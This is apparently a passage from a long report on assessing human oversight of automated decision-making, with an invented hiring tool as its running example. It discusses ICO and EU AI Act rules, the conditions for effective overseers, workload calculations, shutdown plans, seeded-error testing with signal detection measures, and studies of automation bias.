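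The ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), was open for consultation from 31 March to 29 May 2026. The law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expected a final version later in the year, followed by a statutory code of practice. No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

### What the UK regulator found among recruiters

The ICO published a report on recruitment together with the draft. Between March 2025 and January 2026, it spoke to more than 30 employers who had volunteered. According to Inside Privacy, many of them said their tools supported human decisions, but the evidence suggested that the tools often operated without meaningful human involvement. The tools were making decisions with significant effects on candidates, and the employers probably lacked safeguards that the law requires.

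The findings do not show how common the problem is across the country, because the sample was small and the employers chose to take part. But companies that volunteer to discuss their hiring with a regulator are probably more careful than average, so the problem may well be worse than the findings suggest. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

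Above all, an assessor has to check how many recommendations the recruiters change, what they read before agreeing and whether they could have decided otherwise in the time available. The assessor should not simply accept the label "decision support", even though the employer in the invented case would use it in good faith.

### What affected people can demand

Applicants have different rights depending on which law applies.

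| | EU AI Act | EU GDPR | UK GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the rights apply | A high-risk system in a listed field makes a decision or helps a person make one | The decision is solely automated and has a significant effect | The decision has a significant effect and no meaningful human involvement |
| Notice | That the deployer is using the system | That automated decision-making takes place | Information about the decision |
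| Explanation | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Meaningful information about the logic involved | Meaningful information about the logic involved |
| Review by a person | No individual right | Yes, if the decision relies on a contract or consent | Yes |
| Contesting the decision | Only a complaint to a supervisory authority | Yes, if the decision relies on a contract or consent | Yes |

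The right to an explanation in *Article 86* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, also covers decisions that a person made on the basis of an AI system's output. An applicant could use it even if recruiters had reviewed her application carefully. It applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights.

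The practical value of Article 86 is less certain. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and AlgoSoc argues that it may remain secondary to the GDPR. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The exemption for systems already on the market may also keep Article 86 from applying to them. An applicant rejected today would therefore be unwise to rely on it alone.

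An explanation is useful mainly if it helps someone to object. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, insists that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The Court of Justice took a similar view of the GDPR in February 2025, in a case about a company that refused someone a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that a complicated formula is not an adequate explanation. People must be able to understand which of their data the system used and how, and it may be enough to tell them how different data would have changed the result. Telling a job applicant "You would have been invited if your CV had shown no gap" would meet this standard and show them what to challenge.

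Employers worry that candidates will use such information to manipulate the system. The ICO accepts that this risk limits how much employers need to disclose, but still expects them to tell candidates when they use automation, how accurate the tool is and what safeguards exist.

Under data protection law, an applicant loses the special right to have a person review the decision if a recruiter was meaningfully involved in it. This is reasonable if the recruiter did the job properly, but the applicant cannot know that, and the employer has an interest in claiming it. An assessor should therefore recommend that the employer offer a review to everyone the tool recommended for rejection. The employer would then also not have to prove in each case that the involvement was meaningful.

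### Checking whether a complaint channel works

A complaint channel can formally satisfy the law without helping the people who use it. The number of decisions it reverses is a poor measure of whether it helps them, because a low number could mean that the decisions were right or that the reviewers always defend them.

The assessor can test whether the complaint channel works by submitting complaints with known answers. With the employer's agreement, the assessor might prepare 20 fictitious applications that the tool has rejected, ten wrongly and ten rightly according to the employer's own written criteria, and complain about all of them. The reviewers should know that tests take place, but not which complaints are tests. If the channel works, they will reverse most of the wrong rejections and uphold most of the right ones. If they reverse none, they are not correcting the tool's errors,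 and if they reverse all 20, they are giving way to anyone who complains, which is unfair to the applicants who didn't.

The same complaints show how long a reply takes. The GDPR generally allows one month to respond to a request, but the job may be filled by then. The employer should set a reply deadline that still leaves the applicant a real chance of getting the job, or hold an interview place open.

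People also have to be able to find the channel for requesting a review. The assessor can give a few volunteers the rejection email and ask them to request a review without help. If most of them end up at a general contact form, the channel fails the test, however good the reviewers are. The assessor should also check that the reviewer is someone other than the recruiter who confirmed the rejection, reads the application before seeing the tool's recommendation, and can change the result without asking permission.

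Even an excellent complaints channel cannot replace oversight. Suppose one in ten of the 891 applicants rejected each month in the invented case complains, whether or not the rejection was justified. The employer receives about 89 complaints, around eight of them from people it should have invited. If the reviewers decide every complaint correctly, about 73 of the 81 wrong rejections still stand. At 20 minutes per complaint, the reviews take almost 30 hours, half the time the recruiters have for all their other checks.

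The employer can still use the eight justified complaints to help the other 73 people by looking for a pattern. If six of the complaints come from applicants who had career gaps because they cared for a relative, the employer can search the remaining rejections for similar gaps and reconsider those too. An assessor should ask to see the most recent complaint that led to a change in the tool or a review of earlier decisions. If an employer has handled complaints for a year and cannot produce one, either its tool is unusually good or it is correcting individual cases without fixing their cause.

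### Self-determined use has only scattered protection

Article 14 requires human oversight to prevent risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but it does not require that users freely choose the system, understand whom it serves or be able to give it up. Fundamental rights arguably include self-determination, and the recitals of the 2026 amendment support this reading by mentioning personal autonomy. Even so, Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, and Ruth's invented health app is probably not one unless it counts as a medical device.

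The AI Act comes closest to a rule on self-determination in Article 5, which bans manipulation and has applied to systems of every risk class since 2 February 2025. It prohibits subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that aim to materially distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique also leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

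Ruth's app might meet every condition except significant harm. The hidden commission arguably deceives her, and she might not have bought the supplements if she had known about it, but a few unnecessary purchases a month are probably not significant harm. If the supplements made her ill, the app could meet that condition too. The invented shop chatbot that pressures hesitant customers would probably not be banned, for the same reason. This threshold makes sense for a prohibition with heavy fines, but it is too high for an assessment criterion. The hidden commission fails the standard of self-determined use whether or not Ruth is harmed.

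Article 5 also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. It does not specifically name loneliness, so the woman in the café who confides in an AI companion may not be covered. A new ban on systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. It protects the people in the images, who are usually not the system's users.

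Other rules fill some of the gaps. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, providers must ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. EU consumer law prohibits traders from hiding the commercial purpose of what they do, and this prohibition may be a better basis than the AI Act for a complaint about Ruth's app. When a company relies on consent to process personal data, the GDPR requires it to make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it.

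That leaves two of the conditions of self-determined use with very little legal support. Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR contains a general right to reach the same goal without AI, so an employer may be able to require applicants to use an automated process as long as it respects their rights within it. Retained competence has even less protection. The nearest provision is Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires overseers to have the necessary competence. An assessor can treat this as a continuing duty and check every year whether recruiters can still judge an application without the tool's recommendation, but an employer could object that the Act doesn't expressly require such a check.

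## Dividing the tasks and equipping the overseers

The law leaves providers and deployers to decide most of how work is divided between people and an AI system. An assessor has to judge whether that division suits the task and whether the people who check the system have what they need.

### Four levels of system autonomy

Poretschkin and colleagues loosely distinguish four levels by how much an application does without a person. The last column shows a version of the invented hiring tool for each level.

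| Level | What people do | Examples in the catalogue | The hiring tool at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Take every decision, with the application only assisting | Forecasts, decision support | The tool recommends, and a recruiter decides on each application |
| Human-in-the-loop | Confirm or complete tasks that the application has partly done by itself | Personalised recommendations, word suggestions in messages | The tool prepares rejection emails, and a recruiter releases them |
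| Human-on-the-loop | Supervise, step in when something unexpected happens and correct decisions afterwards | Spam filters, automated credit decisions | The tool sends the rejections, and recruiters can withdraw them |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | Decide only whether to use the application and how to set it up | High-frequency trading, robot vacuum cleaners | The tool sends the rejections, and nobody can withdraw them |

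The employer would place its tool at the level of human control. The High-Level Expert Group's definitions have no separate level for human control, so under them the same arrangement counts as "human-in-the-loop". An assessor who finds either label in a brochure therefore has to ask whose definition the provider used.

Like the expert group's labels, the catalogue's levels describe what people are allowed to do, whether or not they do it. An automated credit decision counts as "on the loop" if staff can override it and "out of the loop" if they can't. A bank could therefore improve its classification by adding an override rule to the staff manual, even if nobody ever used it. Poretschkin and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring the provider to explain what the level means in practice and why it is appropriate.

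*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, suggests a stricter approach. It recommends presuming that a system decides by itself where people rely heavily on its recommendations. In the hiring case, the recruiters accept 891 of 900 recommended rejections, so the assessor should treat the tool as rejecting applicants on its own until there is evidence that the recruiters' checks work.

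### Choosing a level

Poretschkin and colleagues want providers to choose the level case by case, considering the field, the context and the application's reliability. That choice is easier to examine with four more specific factors: the stakes, whether people can reverse a mistake, how much time they have to intervene, and whether they can judge the output at all.

Stakes and reversibility are different, though easy to confuse. A spam filter may hide an important message, but the recipient can usually still find it. A rejected job applicant may get an apology only after someone else has taken the job. The EDPS uses the example of a system that picks out people for arrest and search to show that even a quick correction may come too late. The police may release an innocent person as soon as an officer notices the mistake, but the arrest has already happened. If the first effect of an output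 is serious and nobody can undo it, a person should check the output before it takes effect.

An overseer can review a decision only if there is time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, describes air traffic control as a task that nobody can pause, because the aircraft are already in the air. Where a decision has to come faster than a person can think, a confirmation button adds little control. People then have to limit in advance what the system may do and where.

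Providers most easily overlook the last factor. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation in which an organisation installs a machine because it does a job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. A recruiter can see whether an applicant has the required certificate, but can't tell from a CV whether a predicted 40% chance of leaving within two years is correct. People may still be able to judge many such predictions together, for example by comparing them with how long employees stayed. If they can't, no level of human involvement will make the predictions safe to use for a serious decision.

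These factors apply to individual tasks, and one system can perform several. Gaube and colleagues describe insulin pumps for people with type 1 diabetes that adjust the background dose automatically, often while the user is asleep, but rely on the user to start mealtime doses. This division makes sense because users can't confirm doses while asleep but know what they are about to eat. Similarly, where the law allows it, the hiring tool could automatically reject applicants who lack a legally required licence and leave every judgement about suitability to a recruiter.

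### What makes an overseer effective

People given a checking role need to be able to perform it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) derive four conditions for effective oversight from its purpose, which they take to be mitigating risk. A person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it (causal power), they know about the risk and the action (epistemic access), they are able to carry the action out (self-control), and they want to (fitting intentions).

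In their view, someone who meets the first three is morally responsible for mitigating the risk, so an effective overseer is a responsible person with the right intentions. This lets an assessor check in more detail whether the person who is accountable for a system meets the requirements of tracing.

### Causal power

An overseer has causal power if they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. For a factory robot, this may require a stop button. For software that recommends university applicants, Sterz and colleagues think it may be enough that the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report problems to the provider.

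They warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to give people influence. Examples are a broken stop button and an organisation that ignores its overseers' decisions by default. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, an external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

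Managers further down an organisation can also undermine overseers' formal authority. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers were entitled to override the category. The EDPS reports that some local managers, fearing scrutiny from above, discouraged or prohibited this.

Pseudo-options may affect overseers themselves. In the drone-crash experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. Recruiters whose employer gives them a button that offers no meaningful choice may therefore stop feeling responsible for the results.

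The assessor should ask for the written rule that allows recruiters to override the tool and for the last ten overrides, then check whether those applicants got an interview or someone rejected them again at the next stage. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) also covers whether operators can pause the whole system without risk of reprisal when they suspect a wider fault. A recruiter who notices that the tool has rejected every applicant from one college needs that power, because overriding individual rejections would not stop the next ones.

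### Epistemic access

Overseers need to know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy. They don't need to know everything or understand every calculation. Gaube and colleagues divide monitoring into three steps that can fail separately: the relevant information must be available, the overseer must notice it, and the overseer must interpret it correctly.

Gaube and colleagues give the example of hiring software that transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. Poor sound causes transcription errors, particularly for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower the score. A hiring manager who sees only the score can't detect the problem. The example therefore includes a warning tool that monitors sound quality and transcription errors. The manager still has to notice the warning and understand that a low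 score may be due to a bad microphone.

Sterz and colleagues observe that Article 14 of the AI Act covers the correct interpretation of a system's output but doesn't mention its input. The interview example shows why the input matters. For the same reason, the recruiters in the invented case need the original application as well as the tool's summary.

The order in which overseers see information also matters. If they see a score first, it can anchor their judgement and draw their attention to whatever supports it. Sterz and colleagues mention letting overseers form their own judgement before they see the output. This takes longer, so a manager trying to save time may be tempted to remove the step. Explanations don't necessarily solve the problem either, since the EDPS warns that a simple and plausible explanation can increase people's trust in a wrong recommendation.

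Training should include examples of the system's actual mistakes. In the Basque Country, police and judges have used a scoring tool to assess the risk of severe violence between partners, but they reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its results. When checking whether a recruiter understands a similar tool, an assessor can learn more from a ten-minute test than from a training certificate. The assessor asks the recruiter to open a file, explain the score and name two kinds of applicant the tool handles badly.

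Recruiters also rarely find out about their mistakes. The employer learns how well the people it hired perform, but not how well the people it rejected would have performed. It could narrow this gap by interviewing a small random selection of the applicants the tool recommended rejecting and telling the recruiters how those applicants did.

### Self-control

Self-control means that overseers can choose any of the actions open to them and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues take this condition from Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control. Exhaustion and boredom can undermine it. If a job is so uneventful that a normal person can't keep their mind from wandering, the oversight is ineffective and the job's design is at fault.

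In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television show on a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board also faulted Uber for not adequately ensuring that the driver was supervising the car.

A reliable system makes attention harder to maintain. Sterz and colleagues point out that turning to other tasks is rational when a system almost always works, and that a long period without bad consequences can lead to what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Improving the hiring tool might therefore make the recruiters worse at catching its remaining errors.

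The EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during oversight, rotation between tasks, and breaks after especially demanding decisions. An assessor should compare these rules with the rota and the system's timestamps. If the recruiters confirm 20 rejections an hour on Monday morning and 90 on Friday afternoon, the rules are not working.

The University of Stuttgart's *AI cockpit enables better control over artificial intelligence* (2025) describes oversight software that analyses users' current mental capacity and adapts the flow of information to it. The project developed its control screens with partners in traffic management, care and industry. Such software could prevent overload, but it also monitors the overseers, so an employer would need to agree with them on who may see the data.

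### Fitting intentions

Overseers must intend to reduce risks while giving suitable weight to the interests of everyone involved. An assessor can find out what a recruiter's employer rewards, but can't observe the recruiter's intentions directly.

Australia's "Robodebt" system, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax data with the income welfare recipients had reported and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices and had the power and understanding to do so properly. According to the EDPS, however, many processed them without proper review because management's policies and performance targets put volume before accuracy.

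Less extreme conflicts arise when one person holds two roles. Sterz and colleagues use the example of an HR manager who must prevent unfair rejections but also invite only the best candidates. If the only way to correct an unfair result is to invite people who look less suitable on paper, the manager can't fully meet both demands. The two recruiters in the invented case are in this position, and they also want to finish the queue. In the opinion column *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) cites a report that several contractors paid by OpenAI to grade its AI's answers lost their jobs for using AI to do it.

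Making overseers justify their decisions may make them more careful. But if they have to write a report only when they disagree with the system, they may accept a bad recommendation to avoid the paperwork. The assessor should therefore check whether disagreeing takes more paperwork than agreeing, read the recruiters' targets and bonus rules, and find out who appraises their oversight work. A bonus for filling vacancies quickly is a warning sign, especially if the manager who wants the vacancies filled also appraises that work.

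### The workload sum

Lack of time can undermine several of these conditions at once, and it is the easiest problem to detect. The assessor divides the time available by the number of cases:

*minutes per case = hours available × 60 ÷ number of cases*

In the invented hiring case, this gives 60 × 60 ÷ 900, or four minutes per rejection. Whether four minutes is enough depends on the task. The EDPS compares checking that a photograph shows someone driving, which takes a glance, with judging whether it shows a driving offence. Suppose a recruiter needs ten minutes to read an application properly, including the covering letter and references.

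| Situation | Reviews per month | Minutes available for each | Hours needed at ten minutes each | Share that 60 hours would cover at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current volume | 900 | 4 | 150 | 40% |
| Applications double | 1,800 | 2 | 300 | 20% |
| Both recruiters check every current rejection independently | 1,800 | 2 | 300 | 20% |

At the current volume, the employer would need the equivalent of five recruiters instead of two, each spending 30 hours a month on reviews. If it advertised more jobs and applications doubled, it would need ten. The tool would process the extra applications without difficulty, but with the same number of recruiters, the time for each review would fall by half, even if nobody had made a bad decision.

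Independent review by more than one person is a common safeguard, which the EDPS checklist recommends for decisions with a high impact on individuals. As the last row shows, this would leave each recruiter two minutes per file if no hours were added. A second reviewer can also weaken the first one's sense of responsibility, a risk Gaube and colleagues found when they documented two designated overseers in their hiring example.

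*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" when a system produces more than people can review. Repeated approval requests make reviewers less careful until they approve by reflex, and this can go unnoticed for a long time before a serious failure gets through.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) observed how people cope with such a workload in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. They asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee an AI system that had marked student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading everything themselves, then realised that they couldn't finish. They considered checking only some of the work, such as tests with zero or full marks, or students whom the system might have failed wrongly. Some also discussed choosing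 whatever was easiest or most fun to check. The study was small and exploratory, but it suggests that overloaded people will choose for themselves which cases to check. An employer should therefore decide how cases are selected and not leave it to each recruiter.

With 60 hours and ten minutes per file, the recruiters can read 360 of the 900 rejections. They might read the 300 that seem most likely to be wrong, for example because the tool was uncertain or the applicant had a career gap, and a random 60 of the other 600. The random files are important because the tool can also be wrong when its confidence is high. If six of the 60 turned out to be wrong, the recruiters could expect roughly 54 further errors among the 540 unread files.

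This is an honest use of limited time, but the 540 unread rejections would probably be solely automated decisions, and the employer would need a legal basis and safeguards for them. If it can't provide these, it has to find more hours for review or use the tool for fewer vacancies.

The assessor should also ask why the tool makes so many errors. In the invented case, 90 of the 900 recommended rejections are wrong. The EDPS considers a frequent need for human intervention a sign of a deficient system, which should not go into operation until it is fixed. Better oversight would help those 90 applicants, but the provider may help more of them by improving the tool.

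### Shutdown and fallback

A stop function gives people control only if they can manage without the tool. The workload calculation shows how the employer could become too dependent on the tool to switch it off. Without the tool, the recruiters would have to read all 1,200 applications, which would take 200 hours at ten minutes each. With only 60 hours, they would have a backlog of 840 applications after one month. The head of personnel could stop the tool at any time, but she might keep it running even if it discriminated, because she would know that most applicants would otherwise wait for weeks.

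A fallback can do less than the system it replaces. Gaube and colleagues report that many air traffic organisations have basic backup systems with just enough functions to let all aircraft land safely as soon as possible. The employer could likewise plan to fill only urgent vacancies, extend the deadlines for the rest and borrow people from another department who have practised reading applications. Practice matters because recruiters who have worked with recommendations for years may no longer judge applications well without them.

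Poretschkin and colleagues want separate plans for short, medium-term and permanent shutdowns. They also want the provider to check which other systems and work processes depend on the function that might be switched off. If the employer's scheduling software takes its list of interviews from the hiring tool, stopping the tool may also stop the scheduling software. A stop affects only future decisions, so the plan must also specify who will trace and reconsider rejections already sent.

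The assessor should ask the employer for a drill in which it switches the tool off for one week without hiring extra staff, and records how many applications the recruiters handle, how long applicants wait and what else stops working. If the employer refuses because the disruption would be too great, it has shown that its stop function is largely unusable in practice.

### Are the conditions too demanding?

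An employer might object that hardly anyone at work meets these four conditions. People get tired, know their tools imperfectly and care about their bonuses. A small company can't hire ten recruiters or a separate overseer, and if the standard rules out ordinary staff, companies may stop taking it seriously.

Sterz and colleagues offer a partial answer by treating effectiveness as a matter of degree and requiring only that overseers be effective enough for their context. The EDPS similarly accepts lighter oversight where the risk is lower. Someone who checks an AI tool's suggested wording for job advertisements may need only a few minutes to read it and the right to change it.

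Several people can also share the work. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three types of oversight: real-time, in which people check individual outputs; systemic, in which they look for patterns and can change the system; and compliance, in which they enforce legal and contractual duties. In the hiring case, a recruiter could read applications, an engineer at the provider could watch for rising rejection rates in particular groups, and the employer's data protection officer could follow up complaints. The recruiter then needs to recognise a doubtful rejection and know whom to tell, but doesn't need to understand statistical drift.

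However, "effective enough" could be used to justify any arrangement, and Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much is enough in a given context. The employer and the assessor should therefore agree in advance on figures including a minimum reading time, a maximum number of files per shift and the share of wrong rejections that recruiters must catch.

Meeting one condition well also can't make up for failing to meet another. A recruiter with excellent training and full authority can't correct the tool's assessment of an application she has no time to open. If a small employer can't provide the time, it shouldn't keep the same tool and the same volume and count the recruiters as a safeguard. It can use the tool for fewer vacancies, or only to sort applications that a person will read anyway.

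## Testing whether oversight catches errors

Overseers can have enough time, authority and information and still miss the errors that matter. An assessor can test for this by giving them some wrong outputs and counting how many they catch. Few assessments do this, because checking documents is much cheaper.

### From checklists to experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a range of possible tests. The simplest is a checklist based on the wording of Article 14 of the AI Act: the overseer has been told about automation bias, the overseer has been trained, and there is a stop button. The most demanding is an empirical study in which overseers monitor the system for a set time, and researchers record whether they notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override the decisions they should.

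In the invented hiring case, the two recruiters could pass every item on such a checklist and still miss nine out of ten wrong rejections. Adding more requirements, such as a maximum shift length, would not help much, because meeting them would not show whether anyone catches errors.

An empirical study directly measures whether oversight catches errors, but it needs people who can design experiments and interpret the results. The findings may not apply to another employer, or to the same employer after a software update or a change of staff. Small companies will struggle to pay for such studies. Cheaper tests exist, some of them mentioned earlier.

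| Test | Rough cost in the hiring case | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | A few hours of reading documents | Whether recruiters catch any errors |
| Knowledge test | Ten minutes per recruiter | Whether they use their knowledge under time pressure |
| Analysis of logs | A day or two, if the logs are complete | Which recommendations were wrong |
| Seeded-error test | About 13 hours of recruiters' time, plus preparation | Kinds of error that nobody planted |
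| Comparison of two review procedures | Several seeded-error tests and someone to analyse them | Whether the result holds elsewhere |

*How to Test for Compliance* suggests combining the two extremes, for instance by adding an empirical test when a checklist gives unclear results. But a checklist can also give a clear but wrong result, as it would for the recruiters. Where the protection requirement is high, the assessor should run at least a small empirical test even if the checklist shows no problems.

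The paper also warns that without testable standards, an organisation can later defend almost any arrangement as the best possible. This is another reason to agree on the pass mark in advance.

### Planting the errors

A seeded error is a wrong output that the assessor deliberately places among the test cases. Airports have used the idea for years. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a baggage-screening system, required in many countries, that projects pictures of guns or explosives into X-ray images of real bags. Screeners who spot one learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training.

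For the hiring tool, the assessor could prepare 200 fictitious applications, each with a recommendation to reject that is right in 160 cases and wrong in 40. To determine which recommendations are wrong, two experienced recruiters from outside the team judge every application against the employer's written criteria without seeing the recommendation. The assessor replaces any application on which they disagree. The employer's own recruiters then review the 200 files on their usual screen at their usual pace of four minutes per file, which takes 13 hours and 20 minutes in total.

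The planted errors should resemble the errors the tool actually makes. If the tool handles career gaps and foreign certificates badly, many of the 40 applicants should have these. Some errors should be omissions, such as a summary that leaves out a required licence. The assessor must make sure that test files trigger no emails and don't delay real applications.

### Why the override rate misleads

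Suppose the recruiters catch 14 of the 40 seeded errors and wrongly overturn 8 of the 160 correct rejections. They have overridden 22 of 200 recommendations, or 11%. This rate doesn't show whether the overrides were correct, though an employer might present it as proof that its recruiters think for themselves.

Signal detection theory, a method for analysing judgements made on uncertain evidence, separates the two questions. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. In the hiring test, the "signal" is a wrong rejection, and there are four measures:

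- **Hit rate (*H*):** the share of wrong rejections that recruiters overturn, here 14 ÷ 40 = 35%.
- **False alarm rate (*F*):** the share of correct rejections that they overturn, here 8 ÷ 160 = 5%.
- **Sensitivity (*d′*):** how well they can tell wrong rejections from correct ones. The formula is *d′ = z(H) − z(F)*, where *z* converts a share into the point on a standard bell curve below which that share lies. Here it gives −0.385 − (−1.645) = 1.26. Someone who overrides at random scores zero.
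- **Response bias (*c*):** how willing they are to override at all. The formula is *c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]*, which gives about 1.02. A positive value means that they are reluctant.

Three pairs of reviewers could have the same override rate and very different results.

| Reviewers | Wrong rejections caught, of 40 | Correct rejections overturned, of 160 | Override rate | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
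| The two recruiters | 14 | 8 | 11% | 1.26 |
| A better pair | 20 | 2 | 11% | 2.24 |
| A pair who override almost at random | 4 | 18 | 11% | About 0 |

An employer that set its recruiters a target of 11% could therefore get the third pair.

The remedy for missed errors depends on whether low sensitivity or reluctance to override causes them. If the two recruiters kept their sensitivity of 1.26 but had no bias in either direction, they would catch about 29 of the 40 errors, but they would also overturn about 42 correct rejections. The employer could cause this shift without training, by making it easier to override. To catch more errors without more false alarms, recruiters would need more time, better information or more skill.

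The formula for *d′* assumes that the evidence varies in the same bell-shaped way for wrong and correct rejections. This may not be true of job applications, so an assessor should always report the hit rate and false alarm rate alongside *d′*.

Forty errors is also a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the hit rate runs from about 22% to 50%, so the test rules out a hit rate of 70% but not one of 45%. With 160 seeded errors and the same hit rate, the interval would narrow to between 28% and 43%. Neither interval accounts for differences between individuals. If one recruiter caught 11 of her 20 errors and the other caught only three of his, the average of 35% would describe neither of them and would be a poor predictor of a new colleague's hit rate.

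### From the test to a month's work

Suppose the provider has improved the tool since the month described earlier, so that only 5% of its 900 recommended rejections are wrong instead of 10%. If the recruiters performed as they did in the test, they would catch about 16 of the 45 errors, and the other 29 people would be wrongly rejected. Given the confidence interval, the recruiters could catch as few as 10 errors or as many as 23.

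They would also overturn about 43 of the 855 correct rejections. In the test, their review raised the share of correct results from 80% to 83%. In the real queue, with the same hit and false alarm rates, it would lower the share from 95% to 92%, because there would be far more correct rejections to overturn by mistake. If an overturned rejection only leads to a phone interview, rescuing 16 people may still justify 43 unnecessary calls. But an assessor who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the employer should stop checking.

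The assessor can compare the projected figure of about 59 overrides a month, or 6.5%, with the logs. In the earlier month, the recruiters overrode only nine of 900. If they still override only nine, they are behaving differently in the test than at work. Even if all nine overrides were right, the recruiters would be catching 20% of the errors, not 35%.

### Why rarer errors are easier to miss

In the test, one recommendation in five was wrong, but in the live queue one in 20 would be. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory search task in which people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

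Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found a similar effect at a hospital. Over nine months they slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them with known cancers, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. About 1% of the images the radiologists saw during that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 images in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in daily work.

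One explanation is a change in response bias. When nearly every case is normal, it makes sense to call a doubtful one normal too. People may also stop looking sooner. If the recruiters overturned only 2% of correct rejections in their daily work and their sensitivity stayed at 1.26, their hit rate would fall from 35% to about 21%, and they would catch ten of the 45 errors instead of 16. Nobody has shown an effect this large for job applications, since most of the research uses images, but an assessor should treat 16 as an optimistic estimate.

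Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily reduce the number of missed errors. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed data from students who classified images of blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1% of them on average, and a majority vote of seven judgements appeared to miss even more. This can happen because, if each reviewer is independently right with probability *p*, a majority of three is right with probability *p³ + 3p²(1 − p)*, which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. For example, three recruiters who each independently caught 35% of errors would catch 28% by majority vote.

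The employer could instead let any single reviewer reinstate an application. Two independent recruiters would then catch 58% of the errors, but their false alarm rate would rise from 5% to almost 10%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because recruiters who have the same training and see the same screen tend to miss the same errors.

### Experiments on automation bias

Several experiments with professionals resemble the invented test. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The medical reference service epocrates reports that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and that between 13 and 15 of the 20 did not adequately address the errors. *LLM Judges Verify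 Presence, Not Absence* (2026) puts the catch rate at about a quarter to a third for both factual errors and omissions. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. These results suggest that the recruiters' invented hit rate of 35% isn't unrealistic.

General knowledge of AI does not seem to protect people from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the group with error-free advice scored 84.9%, an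 adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Because the first group also received error-free advice on three cases, the loss on the other three was probably larger.

The trial compares bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show how the physicians would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites another experiment, a simulated diagnosis study with 223 healthcare professionals, in which wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below what people achieved without AI.

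Experienced reviewers catch more AI errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

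Some overseers do much better. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a trial of an AI system for heart patients. General cardiologists reported clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of the system's responses. They usually identified these statements, and they made fewer errors overall with the system's help.

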